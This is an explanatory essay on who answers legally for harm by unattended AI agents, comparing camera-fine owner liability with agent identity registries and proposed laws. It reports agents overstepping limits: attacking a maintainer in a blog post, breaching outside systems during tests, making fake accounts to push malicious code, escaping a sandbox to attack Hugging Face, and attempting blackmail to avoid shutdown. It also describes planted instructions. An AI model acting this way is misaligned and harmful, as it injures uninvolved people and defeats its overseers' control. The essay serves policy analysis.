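# Holding someone accountable for autonomous AI agents acting with no human present

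## What goes missing when an AI agent acts with nobody present?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying goods, publishing text or running code, without a person approving each one. Accountability for AI agents concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty when such an action harms somebody. With most older software, an inquiry could start from the person who pressed a key, but an agent can cause harm while everyone connected with it is asleep. An unattended act is one that no human saw or approved when the agent did it. Speed cameras have posed a related problem for traffic law for decades, because they photograph a vehicle but often don't show who was driving it.

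### Who stands behind an agent

An AI model on its own only turns input into output, usually text. To make an agent, programmers wrap the model in more software, which the European think tank Interface calls "scaffolding" in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). The scaffolding carries out what the model proposes, such as opening a page, filling in a form or running a program, then feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, the budget runs out or somebody stops it. A person has to be there only at the start, and timers can restart the agent after that. Interface treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it can work from vaguer goals, take more complex actions and adapt better when circumstances change.

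An agent usually involves several companies and people. The developer trained the model the agent runs on, the provider builds or hosts the agent service, and the deployer is the person or firm the agent runs for, who can start or stop it. One company may be both developer and provider, and a hobbyist who runs free agent software at home is both provider and deployer. In a business, the deployer may be the firm while the person typing the request is an employee. Interface calls the result a "many hands" problem: the more parties contribute to an agent, the harder it is to prove that any one of them caused the harm, and agents that pass work to other agents add still more parties.

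Even a short chain from a user's request to the resulting harm can leave room for argument about who is responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had chosen the goal but apparently not the method.

A stranger can also join the chain without anyone's consent. An agent reads web pages, messages and files as it works, and the model may treat a sentence in one of them as an order. A planted instruction is text that a stranger puts in such a source to make the agent act on the stranger's behalf.

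### Which agent, whose agent, whose fault

When an AI agent causes harm with nobody present, the person harmed may not know which agent acted, which person or firm it belongs to, or whether that person or firm was at fault. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

Even the company that made a model can be unsure which agent acted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The search missed a fourth, from January,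 which the company found only in August. An outsider without the transcripts would find it harder still to detect such an incident. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a February survey of 300 business leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey came from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and has an interest in such findings.

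Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, knew which agent had carried out an attack but had no idea whose agent it was. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. In February 2026, as Willison (2026) recorded at the time, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change to the library, Shambaugh turned it down, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. An agent called "MJ Rathbun" operated the account, running on OpenClaw, a freely available agent program. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own report, traces 59 hours of unbroken public activity by the agent, with the attack appearing eight hours in. Shambaugh took this pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

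Asking the agent did not help. In one comment it referred to guidance from its operator but also said it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised readers not to put much weight on either statement. The operator eventually came forward, still anonymous, and explained that the agent had switched between several models from several companies. Shambaugh's report of this, which the AI Incident Database reprints as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), notes that no one company had the full picture.

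Some operators may hide their names on purpose. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, prints an email from a self-described agent with $4.75 in a digital wallet, 24 hours to turn it into $10, and a rule against borrowing its operator's identity. The email may be untrue, but an operator could easily write such a rule, and people who dealt with the agent would not learn the operator's name. Arkose Labs, in figures that Stojan also reports, found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate. An agent identifier, a code that lets an authority trace an agent to a responsible person or company, would help, but it would not show who was at fault.

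In the matplotlib case, it remained unclear who was at fault even after the operator gave an account. The operator said that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and nobody read the post before it was published. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent could edit the text file that set its personality, so the operator could not say when one of its lines, "Don't stand down", was added. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

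Those odds matter less for judging carelessness than for judging malice. Even by the operator's own account, somebody set an agent to work among strangers, told it not to check back, and left it running for six days after the post appeared. A court could find that careless without deciding who wrote the line in the file, but to find malice it would need proof that the operator was behind the attack.

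### The July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, set agents a security exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs across seven models, including 10 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) revisited this case in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

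The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's staff learned of them on the morning of the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise. Once alerted, they stopped every run within an hour.

None of those affected had any part in the test. They included the maintainer, others the agent messaged, and GitHub, the code-sharing platform. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to reach the users involved, and contacted other affected parties. Without that disclosure, the maintainer would have had little more than a set of false names.

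Both AISI, which deployed the agent, and Anthropic, which developed the model, could be held accountable. AISI set the task, could stop the agent, had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the developer's safeguards against misuse. In a number of runs, its faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, and it accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models grew more capable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the affected runs at nine of the 43 that used Mythos 5, and records that the safeguards Anthropic ships with general release models were off. Yet Anthropic did not place all the blame on AISI. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Alignment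 is the degree to which a model reliably acts as intended and keeps within its limits.

It is hard to determine how much responsibility each side bears. The faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and went outside the test anyway. Nor was it only the model's doing, since a closed network would have kept the same conduct away from the public. In this case the transcripts were preserved and both organisations cooperated, but most people harmed by an agent will have neither transcripts nor cooperation.

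A human attacker's fault would depend largely on what the attacker knew, but that test works poorly for an agent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added information to the agent's working summary showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said that attacking would do real harm when the researchers questioned it separately. Adding an explicit order not to attack reduced this to 3 samples in 25. The researchers note that such an order would normally be in the main instructions, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, a deployer may explicitly forbid an act and find that the agent has done it. The useful evidence about fault is then what AISI and Anthropic could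 have foreseen and which precautions each left out.

### An invented case: 400 tickets in one night

A simpler case makes the choices easier to compare. The firm, the events and all the figures in it are invented.

A ten-person ticket-resale firm runs an agent on a hosted service, and the service uses another company's model. The firm is the deployer, the hosting company is the provider and the model's maker is the developer. One night, with nobody at work, the agent opens 400 accounts with a ticket seller under false names and buys 400 tickets. The law sets a penalty of $100 per account, or $40,000 in all. The seller also loses $30,000.

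In the morning the seller sees what appear to be 400 customers. It has to find out that they were all one agent, then that the agent belonged to the firm, and then why the agent did it. There are four possible causes, and each has a rough counterpart in driving.

| What lay behind the purchases | Counterpart on the road |
|---|---|
| The firm told the agent to do it | The owner was driving |
| An employee used the agent for private gain | A borrower was driving |
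| A stranger planted an instruction | A thief was driving |
| The model had a fault | The car had a mechanical defect |

The match is weakest in the last two rows. The owner of a stolen car can see that it is gone and call the police. An agent following a planted instruction keeps working under the firm's own account, so the firm may not learn of the problem until it receives the penalty notice. A mechanic can inspect failed brakes the next day, but a fault in a model may not recur when someone repeats the task, and the developer holds much of the evidence about it.

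### What it means to answer for an act

Compensation is money paid to the person harmed and is measured by their loss, here the seller's $30,000. A civil penalty is paid to a public authority for breaking a rule. It involves no criminal conviction and need not depend on the loss, so the firm could owe $40,000 even if the seller had lost nothing. A criminal charge is an accusation that someone committed an offence, and it must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. It can lead to a conviction and sometimes prison. For many offences the prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind, which in the ticket case means finding a human who intended the false names. The distinction matters in cases like the AISI incident because a failed attack may leave little loss to compensate, while a penalty for the attempt could still apply.

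Claims for compensation usually rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays even if it took every sensible precaution. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for what an employee did in the course of the job. The firm might be liable this way if the employee bought the tickets as part of the work, but the rule would be much harder to apply if the employee was trading privately. It fits badly when the fault lies in the model, because there may be no human whose wrong the firm could be liable for.

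A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as proved once another is shown. If it is rebuttable, the other side can overcome it with enough contrary evidence. For example, if the authority proves that the agent ran on the firm's account, the law might presume that the firm ordered the purchases. A presumption is stronger than an inference, which a court may draw or decline to draw. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could reasonably infer fault from the fact that an autonomous vehicle ran a red light, without examining the vehicle's data.

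What the firm must do depends on which burden the presumption places on it. A burden of production is a duty to put forward some evidence. The firm might meet it with a log showing that an employee signed in at eleven that night, and the authority would then have to prove its case without the presumption. A burden of persuasion is a duty to convince the court, and whoever carries it loses if the court remains undecided. If the log is genuine but the court still cannot tell whether the firm, the employee, a stranger or the model was behind the purchases, the firm pays $40,000 if it has the burden of persuasion and no penalty if it has only the burden of production.

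## How does a camera fine find someone to charge when nobody saw the driver?

When a traffic camera records a vehicle but not its driver, the authority uses the number plate to look up the registered owner. Some laws presume that the owner was driving, while others make the owner pay no matter who was driving. A few American states have required a photograph of the driver.

### From the photograph to the owner's reply

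A red-light camera uses the traffic signal and sensors near the stop line to detect and photograph any vehicle that fails to stop on red, according to *Red light running* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Minneapolis speed cameras use radar to detect vehicles going at least 10 mph over the limit, then take video and photographs, including the rear plate, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Traffic safety camera pilot Program Details* (2025).

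All the later steps depend on the radar's speed reading being correct. In Minneapolis, an independent company must certify the radar regularly. If a case reaches court, the state's speeding law (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025) allows the reading as evidence only if a trained operator testifies about the set-up and the device has passed a test by an accurate outside method. Even if the speed is correct, the wrong person can be charged, for example if dirt hides a character on the plate or somebody has copied the plate onto another car.

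The register then supplies a name and address. The entry may be out of date because the owner has just sold the car, or it may name a leasing company instead of the customer who has the car. Even a current entry only shows who owns the car. Police in Mendota Heights, a small city near Minneapolis, found they had to look up the registered owner as well as the vehicle. In their slides, which accompany Fawley's (2026) in *Minneapolis traffic safety camera pilot*, they describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

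Next, a person checks the images. Most states give this job to a sworn police officer, but *Administrative Rules and Structures of Speed Safety Camera (SSC) Systems* (Moore-Ritchie and Kienitz, 2024) identifies places in Georgia, New York and Ohio where a trained technician may do it. The reviewer can catch a misread plate or a speed reading that belongs to a car in the next lane. If the camera photographed only the back of the car, the reviewer can't tell from the images who was driving.

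The authority or its contractor then mails a notice to the owner. In Minnesota the notice must be postmarked within 14 days of the violation, or 30 days for a vehicle from another state. A short deadline gives the owner a better chance of remembering who had the car. This step works only if the address is right and somebody opens the letter.

The owner can pay, contest the charge, name another driver where the law allows it, or do nothing. In Minnesota, paying counts as a guilty plea. The City of Minneapolis' *Minnesota Traffic Safety Camera Citation*, a sample form, lists the rights the owner gives up by paying, including a trial and the presumption of innocence. An owner who contests the charge can send information online, and the city attorney's staff may dismiss the case without a hearing.

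The vehicle's owner can transfer the charge to the driver by naming them in a formal statement, called a nomination. In Ohio, an owner who identifies the driver within 30 days is no longer responsible, according to SlashGear's *A Speeding Ticket When You Weren't Even Driving The Car*. This works only if the owner knows who was driving and tells the truth.

The consequences for an owner who does not respond vary widely by state. Minnesota can treat silence as a guilty plea unless the owner appears in court within 10 days and shows that circumstances beyond their control caused the failure. Under California's original red-light law, an authority that could not identify the driver wrote to the registered owner, who had no legal duty to reply, according to Land Line's *States target use of red-light, speed cameras* (2025).

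Official forms can make the consequences look worse than they are. The Minneapolis form warns of an arrest warrant and a possible licence suspension, but the City of Minneapolis' *Traffic Safety Camera Pilot State Law Summary* (2024) lists both as things a camera violation cannot lead to. An owner who has read only the form might well pay a fine they had good grounds to contest.

### Four ways to write the offence

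The same photograph can support quite different charges, depending on the law. The main types of camera-fine law differ in what the authority has to prove and in how an owner who was not driving can avoid the fine.

| Who is liable | What the authority must prove | Main defences | Licence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, with a presumption that the owner drove | The violation and who owns the vehicle | Somebody else was driving; some laws also require that person's name | Possible, because the charge is one of driving |
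| The owner, for permitting the offence | The violation, ownership and permission, though a presumption may supply the permission | The driver took the vehicle without consent, or the owner did not permit the offence | Hard to justify, because the owner need not have driven |
| The owner, whoever drove | The violation and who owns the vehicle | Theft, or a sale or lease before the violation | Usually none |
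| The driver, whom the camera must photograph | The violation and who was driving | The photograph shows somebody else, or is too poor to tell | Often the same as after a police stop |

Minneapolis once had an ordinance that presumed a car's owner or lessee had committed the violation caught on camera. According to a court opinion on FindLaw, the image and proof of ownership or lease created this presumption. To rebut it, the owner had to supply a sworn statement with the driver's name and current address, or a police report that the car had been stolen. If three people shared the car and none of them remembered the trip, an honest owner could provide neither. Minnesota's supreme court struck the ordinance down in *State v. Kuhlman* in 2007.

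An authority can charge the owner with permitting the offence, without claiming that the owner was driving. Moline Acres, a small city in Missouri, tried this. The difficulty is deciding what counts as permitting. If lending the car is enough, almost every owner whose car was not stolen has permitted whatever the borrower did. If the owner must have known that the borrower would speed, a photograph of a number plate is no evidence of that, and the authority needs a witness or a presumption.

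Under strict owner liability, the owner pays the fine no matter who was driving, so nobody has to identify the driver. The owner can ask the borrower for the money, but that is a private matter between them. Chicago used this rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it in *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009). The obvious objection is that it punishes people for something they did not do. Moore-Ritchie and Kienitz worry more specifically that the fines may fall disproportionately on low-income owners, because low-income households are more likely to share vehicles.

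Before legislatures applied these owner rules to cameras, parking authorities had long billed the registered owner, because a parked car normally has nobody in it. The Auto Channel's *U.S. States Automated Enforcement Laws* (2009), which reproduces an IIHS summary, notes that a few jurisdictions treated camera citations like parking tickets, with the owner liable. In the Chicago case, the judges called the city's camera procedures "functionally identical" to those for parking tickets, according to Government Technology's *Federal Court Rules Photo-Enforcement Programs Constitutional*.

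Camera programmes adopted the small fines and the lack of licence points along with the owner's liability. Moore-Ritchie and Kienitz put typical owner fines at $40 to $100 and report that 18 of the 20 states with active speed-camera programmes in 2022 kept violations off the owner's driving record. These light penalties make it easier to accept charging an owner who may not have been driving. They also let a persistent speeder keep a clean record by paying each fine, and Minnesota officials interviewed by the researchers doubted how well a fine-only system would work.

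### The states that photograph drivers

When the Chicago ruling came out, Government Technology counted 25 states with camera enforcement. Only Arizona, California, Colorado and Oregon photographed the driver. A photograph of the driver allows heavier penalties because it ties the violation to a person. IIHS's *Safety camera laws* (2026) lists penalties in Arizona of up to $250, with two points for running a red light and three for speeding, the same as after a police stop. Oregon also applies its ordinary traffic penalties. Colorado photographs drivers too, but gives no points for camera violations.

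California required the driver to be identified before a red-light camera fine could be imposed. The California Highway Patrol's *Automated Photo Red-Light Enforcement* (2019) confirms that state law made the driver liable, not the registered owner. A violation carried a $100 base fine, about $400 in fees and one point on the driver's record. According to Land Line, state senator Angelique Ashby said that the rules made fines hard to collect, and that Sacramento and other cities had dropped their programmes because costs exceeded revenue.

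Ashby was arguing for SB 720, a bill that removed the need to identify the driver by charging the vehicle's owner instead. Since January 2026, California cities have been able to opt into a scheme that lets them send the owner a civil penalty based only on a photograph of the rear plate. The fine for a first violation is $100, and the driving record is not affected. The City of Sacramento's *Automated Red Light Camera Enforcement Program* compares the new penalty to a parking ticket. Cities that do not opt in remain under the older law, under which a driver who runs a red light can get a licence point.

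In May 2026, 31 states and the District of Columbia allowed speed or red-light cameras, by a count from the IIHS table. All 31 states allowed speed cameras somewhere, and 25 allowed red-light cameras. The permission is often narrow. Indiana allows speed cameras only at highway work sites while workers are there, and Utah requires a police officer to be present. Not every state that allows cameras uses them. IIHS's *Speed safety cameras* (2025) found speed cameras in use in 26 states and the District of Columbia.

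### Minnesota's pilot law

Minnesota's pilot law, passed in 2024, is a useful example because it combines parts of several designs. Section 169.147 of the state's statutes, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Traffic Safety Camera System Pilot Program*, covers who may run the cameras and how. The penalties and defences are in the state's speeding and traffic-signal laws.

Suppose a camera near a Minneapolis school records a car going 32 mph in a 20 mph zone. The owner, or the lessee if the car is leased, is guilty of a petty misdemeanor, the state's lowest grade of offence, which carries a fine but no jail. A first violation brings only a warning. After a second, the owner can pay $40 or take a free traffic safety course, which ends the case without a conviction. From the third on, the fine is $40, with no course option. The fine doubles to $80 if the car was going 40 mph or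 more. Red-light violations follow the same steps, with a $40 fine.

It isn't entirely clear what counts as a second violation. Under the statute, the warning goes to "a person who commits a first offense", but Minneapolis tells owners that another violation in the same vehicle will bring a citation. The result is the same for somebody with one car and no other drivers, but it may differ for a family with two cars and three drivers.

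The law gives the owner seven defences. Four concern the vehicle: a thief had it, the owner had already transferred it, a leasing company has named the customer, or it was an emergency vehicle on duty. The owner also owes nothing if a court has convicted someone else of the same violation, or if the owner was driving because of a medical emergency and a doctor confirms it in a sworn statement. The last defence is much broader, because it covers any owner who provides a sworn statement that they were not driving, and they do not have to say who was.

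This makes Minnesota's rule weaker than it first appears. The owner is liable whoever drove, but in practice a signed statement that the owner was not driving ends the case. The text gives the authority no way to rebut the statement, and the camera would be little help anyway, because the law forbids it to record images that identify anyone. The city can't easily charge the real driver either, because camera evidence of speeding can be used only against the owner or lessee. Another clause would keep that evidence out of a prosecution for lying in the statement. The wording also leaves a question about company cars, because on a literal reading a company could always truthfully swear that it was not driving.

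Minnesota is much stricter when a driver ignores a flagger (a worker directing traffic) in a work zone. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Signs, Signals, Markings* (2025) makes the vehicle's owner liable for a $300 fine unless a court convicts somebody else or the vehicle was stolen, though it exempts leasing companies that keep a record of their customers. Swearing "I wasn't driving" is no defence. The same legislature chose a fine more than seven times as large as the camera fine, with far fewer ways to avoid it, so the leniency of the camera law was a policy choice.

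Most people cannot lose their licence over a camera violation, and it stays off their driving record. Holders of commercial licences get neither the warning nor the course, and the violation goes on their record even if it happened in a family car and even though the camera cannot show that they were driving. Federal rules forbid states from hiding commercial drivers' traffic convictions. A federal lawyer advised Minnesota in 2023 that this ban did not cover administrative speed-camera citations where the driver was not identified and no conviction resulted, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Minnesota Speed Safety Camera (SSC) Program* (2025). The pilot does produce convictions, which probably explains why commercial licence holders are treated differently.

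Only two cities, Minneapolis and Mendota Heights, may issue fines under the pilot, which runs from August 2025 to July 2029. State officials may use cameras in highway work zones, but only to send warnings. Minneapolis must keep its police department out of the programme and have its own civilian employees issue the citations, while Mendota Heights must use a sworn officer. A contractor can supply equipment and mail the letters, but its staff cannot issue citations and its pay cannot depend on the number issued. The cities must put up warning signs and may place cameras only within 2,000 feet of a school or in a highway work zone.

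In its first three months, the Mendota Heights camera monitored 121,471 vehicles, and the police sent 1,401 warnings and 30 citations. By the time of the report, owners had paid 19 of the citations, five owners had taken the free course, which cancels the fine, five cases were open and one was going to court. Because most owners had paid when they could have taken the course, the police concluded that they were not explaining it properly.

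Minneapolis sent far more notices. In the last months of 2025 it issued 29,504 warnings and 4,325 citations and collected $22,520, according to CBS News' *Speeding declined at all 5 Minneapolis traffic camera sites, city report says*. With a minimum fine of $40, that covers at most 563 citations, or about 13%. The city expected more payments in 2026, and some owners will have taken the course, so not all the other owners escaped. It is harder to find out how many swore they were not driving. The 2024 act, reprinted in the City of Minneapolis' *Traffic Safety Camera Pilot Provisions Adopted During 2024 Minnesota State Legislative Session* (2024), requires each city to report its warnings, citations, course-takers and revenue, but not the number of sworn denials.

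## Can an agent carry the equivalent of a number plate?

Minneapolis could send out thousands of camera citations because every car carried a plate and the state kept a register of owners. AI agents have neither, and without some way to trace an agent to a person or company, an authority cannot send its owner a fine. In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for official agent identities and said Estonia might become the first country to create them.

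### What a plate does

A number plate is useful because each number belongs to one vehicle, anybody behind the vehicle can read it, the register links the number to a person or company that can pay a fine, and a public authority checks that link. The police can also stop a car that has no plate.

A car has one body with a chassis number stamped into it, so it is clear what the plate belongs to. An agent is a running program, and a firm can start 50 copies in a minute, give each a different task and delete them all within hours. An agent identifier could belong to the model, to one running copy or to the account that pays for the copies, but only the account is likely to still exist a month later.

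Other people can see a car on the road, but a website receives only what an agent's software sends. Judging by the Arkose Labs figures, most agents currently send nothing a website could rely on. An agent can also pass for a human customer, as the UK AI Security Institute's test agent did when it created fake accounts.

The information linking an agent to a legal person often exists, but it is split among several companies, and an investigator has to get each part separately. The hosting company has a payment card on file, the model's developer has a customer account, and the website has whatever name the agent typed in.

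Few of these names have passed an official check. Banks are the main exception, because "know your customer" rules require them to verify who opens an account. An agent that pays with a firm's bank card can therefore be linked to one verified name, but the shop that takes the payment can't see the bank's records.

### One company, 700 agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

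*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates two problems that such a case raises. Thin identity links an AI's act to the human or company behind it, here OpenAI. Thick identity means sorting AIs into separate agents that last over time and have coherent goals of their own. For Hugging Face, that would mean deciding whether the attackers were one agent, 700 agents or something in between.

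Even thin identity can be hard to establish. In the article's imagined case from 2030, a home user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the version of the assistant recorded in the logs. Arbel and colleagues add that even honest users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, since any user might be sued. There is therefore good reason to doubt that a purely voluntary register would catch the cases that matter.

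Arbel and colleagues' argument for thick identity starts with an employee who commits murder at work. The law may hold the employer responsible for a crime the employer could have prevented, but it also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could simply have chosen not to carry it out. Arbel and colleagues think that agents will often be in the employee's position, because their users can't foresee or watch every decision. If a penalty made it harder for an agent to reach its goal, a competent agent would avoid the conduct that led to the penalty. This deterrence works only if the penalty falls on the right agent. The argument doesn't depend on agents being conscious.

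It does depend on agents weighing penalties before they act, and there is little evidence that they do. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, which suggests that models can act to protect their own operation. The experiments don't show that the prospect of a fine would restrain an agent during a task. The replay of the AISI incident doesn't show this either, because the researchers did not test whether a penalty on the agent itself would have stopped the attack.

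Fining owners can work without detailed identification of each agent, since vehicle registers don't identify drivers either. How agents are counted can still matter if the penalty rises with repeat violations. If a law copied Minnesota's first-offence warning and gave one to each new agent, a firm could avoid fines by starting a new copy every night. The simplest solution is to count violations per deployer rather than per agent.

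### A pseudonym with a name behind it

A passer-by learns very little from a number plate, because the owner's name is kept in a register. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a similar design for agents, which came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. It relies on a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code that ties an agent to a responsible person or company without revealing their name.

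In the invented case, the ticket-resale firm's agent would register with a third-party registry before doing any business. The registry would record the firm as the agent's principal, the legal person it acts for. The agent would then present its identifier to the ticket seller. Depending on how risky the sale looked, the seller could ignore the identifier, ask the registry only whether it exists, or ask for parts of the agent's profile.

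The profile would normally list the models the agent runs on, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. It would also name the principal and state what the agent may do and who gave it that authority. Other fields, such as a short description of the agent's goal, could depend on the industry. The agent, or in practice whoever configures it, can control which parts of the profile a website may see.

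In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each website gets a different code for the same user, so two websites can't combine their records. The ticket seller would then see the same code each time the agent returned and could notice that one agent had opened 400 accounts. But if the agent made 400 copies of itself and each copy registered separately, the seller would again see 400 apparent customers. Hadfield and colleagues ask for a protocol that can follow agents as they split, copy themselves and merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't specify a mechanism. A registry could solve the counting problem by giving each website one code per principal instead of one per agent, but the website could then link all of a person's agents.

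The proposal is less definite about when the registry should reveal the name. Counterparties could send it tracing requests "as necessary", or a neutral third party might hold the sensitive data and disclose it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. The difference matters to victims. A city can look up a plate itself and mail a notice within days. A ticket seller who lost $30,000 could probably afford to go to court for a name, but somebody in Scott Shambaugh's position, who was insulted in a blog post but lost no money, might not.

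This scheme needs no new law or public body, and Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin with existing technical standards. But joining would be voluntary. The registry would help careful sellers deal with careful firms, but a firm planning to open 400 accounts under false names would have good reason to stay out unless sellers required registration.

### A company owned by humans and run by AIs

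Arbel and colleagues would instead have agents act through a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AIs. Like any corporation, it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a shorter piece by the same three academics on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a version in which the owners disclose who they are when they form the company, and any change of ownership goes on a public record. The government then issues a digital key. This relies on public-key cryptography, which banks and web browsers already use. The holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone can check the signature without learning the secret. The owner gives the key to a managing AI, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $200 or only to read documents.

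Thin identity follows from the ownership record, because anyone who receives a signed order can trace it to the company's owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp would hold both. The managing AI would therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since a rogue subordinate could waste the assets or provoke a lawsuit. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. On this theory, the survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals, and the law could influence them by threatening their assets.

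The A-corp is less useful when an agent acts without signing. In the scheme Arbel and colleagues outline, an act legally counts as the company's only if it carries the company's certificate. This protects the company from impostors and works well for contracts and loans. But an agent that breaks into a booking system has no reason to sign anything, so the victim would have to trace it by other means.

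An A-corp may also have too little money to pay what it owes. The ticket firm could form one with $500 in the bank, which would cover neither the $40,000 penalty nor the seller's loss. Hadfield and colleagues warn that legal personhood for agents could help people escape liability this way, and they doubt that accountability requires personhood. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the human owners liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. But this test is close to negligence, so the authority would have to prove more than who owned the company.

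Legislators have already taken up parts of the idea. Argentina's government sent congress a bill on 29 May 2026 for "Automated Companies" run by AI agents, which was still under consideration in August. Hadfield and colleagues report that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July. The Argentine bill makes the company liable, with its assets, for harm its agents cause. It requires the word "Automatizada" in the company's name, but it does not require registries of agents, keys or disclosure of the owners. As the three academics point out, a victim would still have to find out which company's agent caused the harm.

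The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The academics reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least put them under legally recorded names. This is a fair answer to Harari's worry about anonymous companies, but it supports registration more than personhood, because a government could also register agents that ordinary firms own directly.

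### Senator Warner's registry

The AI AGENT Act, a bill from US senator Mark Warner, would make the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, responsible for registration. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine later described it as pending before the Senate's commerce committee.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* treats the U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) as consumer protection for online commerce. The bill's main purpose is to open large platforms to outside agents. Under the June text, a platform with more than 50 million American customers in a month would have to admit users' agents on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, an agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent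 uses the platform's interface.

The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register. The agency or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that a provider was meeting its duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agents breached those duties. It would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

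*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes an FTC registry for trusted AI agents, but the June draft registers the providers. That makes it closer to a list of licensed taxi companies than to a register of number plates. In the ticket case, it would lead the seller to the hosting company, but the seller would still need the company to reveal which customer's agent it was. The draft requires the agent to keep real-time records of its actions, but it gives access to the user and exempts records the user has told the agent to delete. A seller would probably need help from the FTC or a court.

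Most of an agent's duties in the draft also protect its own user. It must guard the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and follow the user's directions. An agent that bought 400 tickets exactly as the firm wanted might break few of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill leaves open how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide a loss when a properly authenticated agent acts without authority. The draft directs the national standards institute to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, which would supply some of what a number plate provides.

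### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone furthest towards a public register, though it has scaled back its plan. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a statement of 17 June, described "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies or organisations. Each agent would have limited powers, such as only viewing data or drawing up payments below a set amount. Michal said it had to be clear who was ultimately responsible, but the statement included no liability rule or starting date.

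In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) wrote that Estonia's plan only extended its existing system for letting one person act for another. Ilves was responding to some headlines that suggested Estonia was about to give legal rights to machines.

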